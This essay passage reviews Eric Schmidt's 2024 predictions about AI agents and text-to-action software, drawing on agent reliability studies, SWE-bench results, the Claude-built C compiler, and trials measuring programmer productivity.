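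Small error rates compound over 1,000 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. For a 50% chance, each step must succeed about 99.93% of the time.

Checking each step can make an agent more likely to finish a task. Suppose a perfect checker examines every step and the agent gets one more try at any step it fails. A step then goes wrong only if both tries fail, which happens once in 10,000 times, and the chance of finishing rises to about 90%. If the checker misses one error in ten, the chance drops to about 34%. Almost all the failures then come from mistakes the checker missed, so a better checker would help more than further retries.

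Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested a related method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the strategy and asked for one move at a time. For each move, they sampled answers until one led the others by three votes, discarding any that were suspiciously long or badly formatted. The system made every move correctly.

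If a model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, a vote that stops at a lead of k picks the right answer with this probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k at 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million steps, and a 1,000-step task succeeds 99.9% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent. If the model misreads a problem the same way every time, voting will only confirm the mistake. The Tower of Hanoi also suits this method unusually well, because the strategy is known and each move depends only on the current position. A drug-discovery recipe has neither advantage, and some of its steps take weeks to check.

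The claim Schmidt passed on has therefore come true for tasks that divide into small, well-defined steps. His own prediction of 1,000-step recipes for medicine, materials and climate is not due until May 2029.

### Agents at work

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that this had not happened. Agents could handle multi-step programming tasks, but nothing comparable had appeared for other work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought "Decade of the Agent" was more accurate than the year of the agent.

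The best measurement from that year supports Newport. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken more than 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compared the agents' work with the freelancers' and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

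However, Newport places the programming agents Claude Code and Codex in "previous years", but Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released its Codex agent that May. So agents did enter one well-paid occupation, programming, in the year he calls a failure. This is the best reply to his argument, though it doesn't refute his point about other office work. He goes too far in concluding that nobody knows how to build digital employees, since a year of poor products is weak evidence about what developers will achieve next.

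Better evidence is available from 2026, most of it from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often its researchers' agents finish a job without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for jobs of four to eight hours. It also reports that the rate varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

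These results are far below what one might expect from METR's chart. A horizon of a working week means 50% success on tasks of about 40 hours, but OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than 50% of the time on jobs of two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates an even larger gap at 80% reliability. From an index of general ability, he estimates that METR's method would have given the best model a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. He puts that at 133 times the horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the horizon from Google's, so those horizons would be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

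Naam is right that the chart is a poor guide to how much of a job an agent can take over, but his ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. The tasks also differ in kind. METR's are self-contained, and it compares agents with people new to the project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code and may need two hours for something that would take a newcomer days. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* likewise objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace office workers.

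*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but they have no comparable way to mark a research idea.

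Agents still often need human help on long tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

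## Text to action: software made on request

Within a year of Schmidt's talk, several companies were selling products that turn a written request into working software. Within two years, agents had written programs as large as a working compiler. But no product could carry out the whole command Schmidt gave as his example, partly because some of it breaks the law or depends on other people. There is weaker evidence for his prediction that programmers would become at least twice as productive.

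### A programmer for everyone

Schmidt defined text to action for the class as "language to Python". Python is the programming language used for most AI work. Code is useful here because it can operate almost anything a computer controls, from a spreadsheet to a drone.

In the Scraps from the Loft transcript, Schmidt imagined every person on the planet having a programmer who costs little and does as asked. He said he wasn't talking about turning lights on and off. Besides a copy of TikTok, he suggested asking for a rival to Google with web search and generative AI, built in 30 seconds.

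Paying ChatGPT users already had a modest form of text to action. From July 2023, they could ask for a chart or a file conversion, and the model would write and run the Python code for it. The prediction therefore has to be judged on larger tasks, such as building complete applications or changing large existing programs.

### The TikTok command

The American government was trying to ban TikTok at the time. Schmidt said that if the app were banned, each student should tell a language model to copy it and take its users and music. The command had eight parts, and the obstacles to carrying them out are very different.

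| Part of the command | What it takes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the app | Code to upload, store, recommend and play videos | Technical for a small version; servers and money for a large one |
| Take the users | Their account data, or their agreement to move | The law and other people's choices |
| Take the music | Recordings and the right to play them | The law |
| Add my preferences | A description of the user's tastes | Very little |
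| Finish in 30 seconds | Very fast writing and testing | Technical |
| Release it | A web host, or an app store's approval | Little for a website; outside review for a phone app |
| Check after an hour whether it is viral | Usage records and a definition of "viral" | Little, though an hour provides few data |
| If not, do something different | An agent running in a loop | Working out why people stayed away |

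Attracting users is the hardest part of copying TikTok, and better code would not solve it. People open TikTok because other people post there, so a perfect copy with no users would have little to show them. Schmidt understood this well. He told the same class that AI companies had to work fast because their systems have network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

Later in the class, Schmidt qualified the part about music, saying he was not arguing that anyone should steal it illegally (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok's IP*). He explained that a Silicon Valley entrepreneur whose product took off would hire lawyers to "clean the mess up", and that if nobody used the product, the theft wouldn't matter. This barely retracts his advice, since the entrepreneur still takes the content first and deals with the owners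 afterwards.

A line of code is roughly ten tokens, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 300 lines within the 30-second limit, enough for a simple web page. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, or about 3,000 lines in the same time. That might be enough for a very basic video site, but it would leave no time to test it.

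### An informal trial

Ftrain's *Checking In on the Magic* describes an attempt to try the command with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about a year after the talk became news. Ftrain is the personal site of Paul Ford, who almost certainly wrote the essay. Ford is a writer and programmer who co-founded Aboard, a company that sells AI-built software. The essay mentions that the latest version of Replit, an app builder, sometimes debugged itself for three hours, which suggests a date of September 2025 or soon after.

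Claude Code refused the full command because it involved copying TikTok's code, stealing user data and infringing music copyright. It offered to help with an original video platform instead. Ford then typed "make me a short-form video platform". The agent produced a single web page with an upload button that did nothing when he clicked it. Even a working button would have given him what he called "a social network of one", because the page had no server to share his videos with other people.

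Ford thought a few hours or a day of work might produce a basic version for a dozen people. He found AI good at configuring servers but doubted it could release something this complex by itself. He considered the 30-second limit far from achievable.

This was one run of one product, with a six-word request and apparently no second attempt. Models give different results each time, and a user who reported the broken button might well have got it fixed. The run is still a fair test of what Schmidt described, because his imaginary user gives one order and does not follow up. The refusal shows only that Anthropic had trained its model to decline such requests.

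Ford also wrongly writes that Schmidt "didn't offer a time frame". Schmidt said "in the next year" a few minutes before the command and "very soon" immediately after it. But he was talking about text to action in general, and it would be unfair to hold him to every detail of a deliberately extravagant example.

### Coding agents at the two deadlines

Cognition, an American start-up, announced a coding agent called Devin in March 2024, a month before the talk, but few people could use it. Products for the public soon followed. Replit released an agent that builds and hosts applications in September 2024, and a competitor, Bolt, came out in October. Devin went on general sale in December. Claude Code was also released within a year of the talk, but Codex came out a month after that year ended.

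Text to action therefore met the one-year deadline if having a product on sale is enough. Counting the year from the August upload gives the same result, since all of these launches came after it.

SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark of the period, gives some idea of how well the agents worked. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The agent receives the report or request with the project's code, and has to change the code to resolve it. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, some to check that the problem is solved and others to check that nothing else has broken. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that professional developers had reviewed for fairness.

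| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Devin, on part of the original benchmark | 13.9% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the rest because the original benchmark included some unfair problems. Even so, coding agents went from failing most of these tasks to completing most of them before the one-year mark.

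A more striking example came in February 2026, two months before the second deadline. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described using 16 agents to build a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in fees, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code, in the programming language Rust, that could compile the Linux operating system. The code it produced ran slowly, and the compiler relied on an existing one for a few steps.

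Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the system that kept the agents working. Mistakes were easy to find because he could compare the agents' results with those of GCC, a mature compiler. A new video app has no such reference, and tests can't show whether anyone will enjoy using it. Schmidt had told the class that there must be "tests for efficacy". By spring 2026 agents could do very large jobs when such tests existed, and the capability had gone well beyond a product on sale. Schmidt's phrase "actually does what you want" still overstated what they could do with a vague request from someone who can't check the code.

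### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark it helped create. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives the two reasons: models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests in OpenAI's audit rejected correct solutions. The problems and their fixes are public, so they easily end up in training data. A model that remembers a fix can score well without being able to solve a new problem of the same difficulty.

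OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of problems that models most often failed, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the request. A model could pass such a test by luck or by remembering the original fix, so scores above about 84% are weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 4.5 was already close to that level. The earlier rise from 14% to 62% is too large to dismiss, but small differences between the later models mean very little.

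Code can also pass the tests without being good enough for a project to accept. METR, which produced the task-length measure, asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review solutions that had passed. In March 2026 it reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions, for reasons that included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program.

Later benchmarks are designed to measure this directly. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the company's comparison. The result came seven months after the two-year mark, so it can't count towards the forecast, but it suggests the best agents still fell short of a maintainer's standard about half the time on difficult work.

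Also after the deadline, Jarred Sumner reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that Claude had converted about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. As with the compiler, the agents had something to check their work against, in this case the existing program.

### Have programmers become twice as productive?

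Schmidt told the class that programmers' productivity would "at least double", but he gave no date. Of the companies he had backed in this field, he was most interested in Augment. It aimed its product at teams of 100 programmers working on millions of lines of code that nobody fully understood.

Brynjolfsson was more cautious after Schmidt left the room. He told the students that AI helped moderately good programmers most, that the best gained little, and that complete beginners couldn't use the code because they couldn't spot its errors. Field experiments from that period found gains well short of doubling. Cui, Demirer and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, to randomly chosen developers at three companies. Among the 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks.

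METR's first trial produced a much worse result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them taking an hour or two, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

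The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They spent less time writing code but more time prompting, waiting and checking the results. The trial ran from February to June 2025, so it is good evidence about skilled programmers near the one-year mark. It is much weaker evidence about beginners or people starting a new project, who can't draw on deep knowledge of existing code. The gap between belief and measurement may be the most useful finding, because most reports of huge gains come from programmers' own estimates.

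Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it published early results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, and that interval also included zero.

Doubling productivity means halving the time a job takes. A saving of 18% makes a programmer about 1.2 times as productive, and even the largest saving in the interval gives only 1.6. But METR warned that its figures were probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some jobs because they might have to do them without AI. Those were probably the jobs on which AI helped most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to time any one job.

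Faster coding also has a limited effect on the whole job. If coding takes a fraction c of a programmer's time and AI makes it s times faster, productivity rises by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If coding is 40% of a programmer's job, AI that did all of it instantly would make the programmer only 1.67 times as productive, because meetings, design and review would take as long as before. To double productivity, AI would have to take over some of that work too.

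Schmidt offered more dramatic evidence at a conference in March 2026. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), he describes a programmer at a start-up who writes a specification and a test, starts the agent at seven in the evening and finds the finished work in the morning. Schmidt said the same work would have taken him and ten programmers at Google six months. As with the compiler, a good test lets the agent work alone. But this is one person's best example, and Schmidt was involved with the start-up. In *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), an interview from May, he still described the big increase in software productivity as about to happen. At the two-year mark, doubled productivity was plausible for some programmers, but nobody had shown it for the profession as a whole.

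### A bigger effect than social media?

Schmidt's broadest claim was that the three developments, "delivered at scale", would affect the world far more than social media had. He called social media's impact "horrific", so he wasn't only promising benefits. When a student asked why the combination mattered, he said long context windows would keep models up to date. A model took about 18 months to prepare, train and fine-tune, so it was always behind the news, but users could paste in whatever had happened since. Agents would speed up science, and text to action would supply cheap programmers.

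The three came together in one product by March 2026, when Claude Code could run Claude Opus 4.6 with a million-token window. Schmidt never said when the effect would follow or how to measure it. A fair comparison would measure how many people use agents, rather than ordinary chatbots, and how much their lives change as a result. Economists have a good method for measuring the change. In 2018 Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, and found that they became slightly happier, less informed about the news and less polarised. Researchers could pay people to give up agents in the same way and measure their income, output and free time.

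AI has reached users faster than Facebook did. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT, while Facebook took eight years to reach a billion monthly users. But most of OpenAI's users use a chatbot, so the figure is not a good measure of how widely people use agents that write software. Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, only a year after its release, but Meta's revenue in 2025 was about 80 times as large.

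Schmidt said in March 2026 that the world was "10 or 15%" of the way into AI's impacts. That is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than a claim that AI had already had a larger impact than social media. The effect he predicted had not clearly arrived after two years, but he set no deadline, so this doesn't make him wrong.

### How Schmidt renewed the forecast

On 9 April 2025, exactly a year after the class, Schmidt testified to a committee of the House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), he argued that programming and mathematics were especially suited to rapid progress because a computer can check the results without physical experiments. He said AI could work out what code it needed, write it and improve it "all without human intervention". He gave no date, but his reasoning has held up well, because the compiler and the Bun conversion both succeeded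 on work that a computer could check.

He made a much bolder prediction the next day at a Washington conference on AI and biotechnology. According to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, he said that within a year "the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI programmers". The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he chairs, released the conversation as *Episode 75* (2025).

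Schmidt presented this as what "we believe, as an industry", and others were saying similar things. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would be writing all code within a year (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). The two forecasts are easy to confuse, but Amodei's can come true while Schmidt's fails if AI writes the code and a person decides what to build and checks the result.

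Schmidt's prediction did fail. Its deadline was 10 April 2026, and his own account from two weeks earlier contradicts it. He said AI could do everything he had been able to do as a programmer, and that programmers were having to become directors of a programming system. But he also said people still had to control these systems, and that the very best programmers would become more valuable. In May he described programmers at the cutting edge setting tasks for about ten AI agents before lunch and again before going home. He now expected the number of people in software to fall, but didn't say when or by how much.

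His wider timetable has also moved. In May 2024 he told Gardels that the three developments would profoundly change the world in three or four years, or by May 2028 at the latest. The Harvard Crimson (2025) reported in December that he expected AI to change every aspect of human life within four years, or by the end of 2029. The two claims are worded differently, but the later one allows at least another year and a half.

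The latest coverage came in October 2026, from Schmidt's interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages the fund, released it on its podcast *In Good Company*. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), says that programming faces enormous change and that experts expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, in five to ten years. In April 2025 Schmidt had said three to five. The summary doesn't make clear whether he shares the experts' view, so he may not have changed his estimate.

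By then his forecast about jobs extended well beyond programmers. *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026) reports that Schmidt told Tangen a company with 10,000 employees probably had "a couple of thousand people who you don't need", mainly those who coordinate other people's work. He also mentioned a friend who had recently laid off 20% of his staff, the same proportion, so the estimate may rest largely on one company. Fore adds that Schmidt owns about 1% of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth $20 billion if the company goes public at its target valuation.
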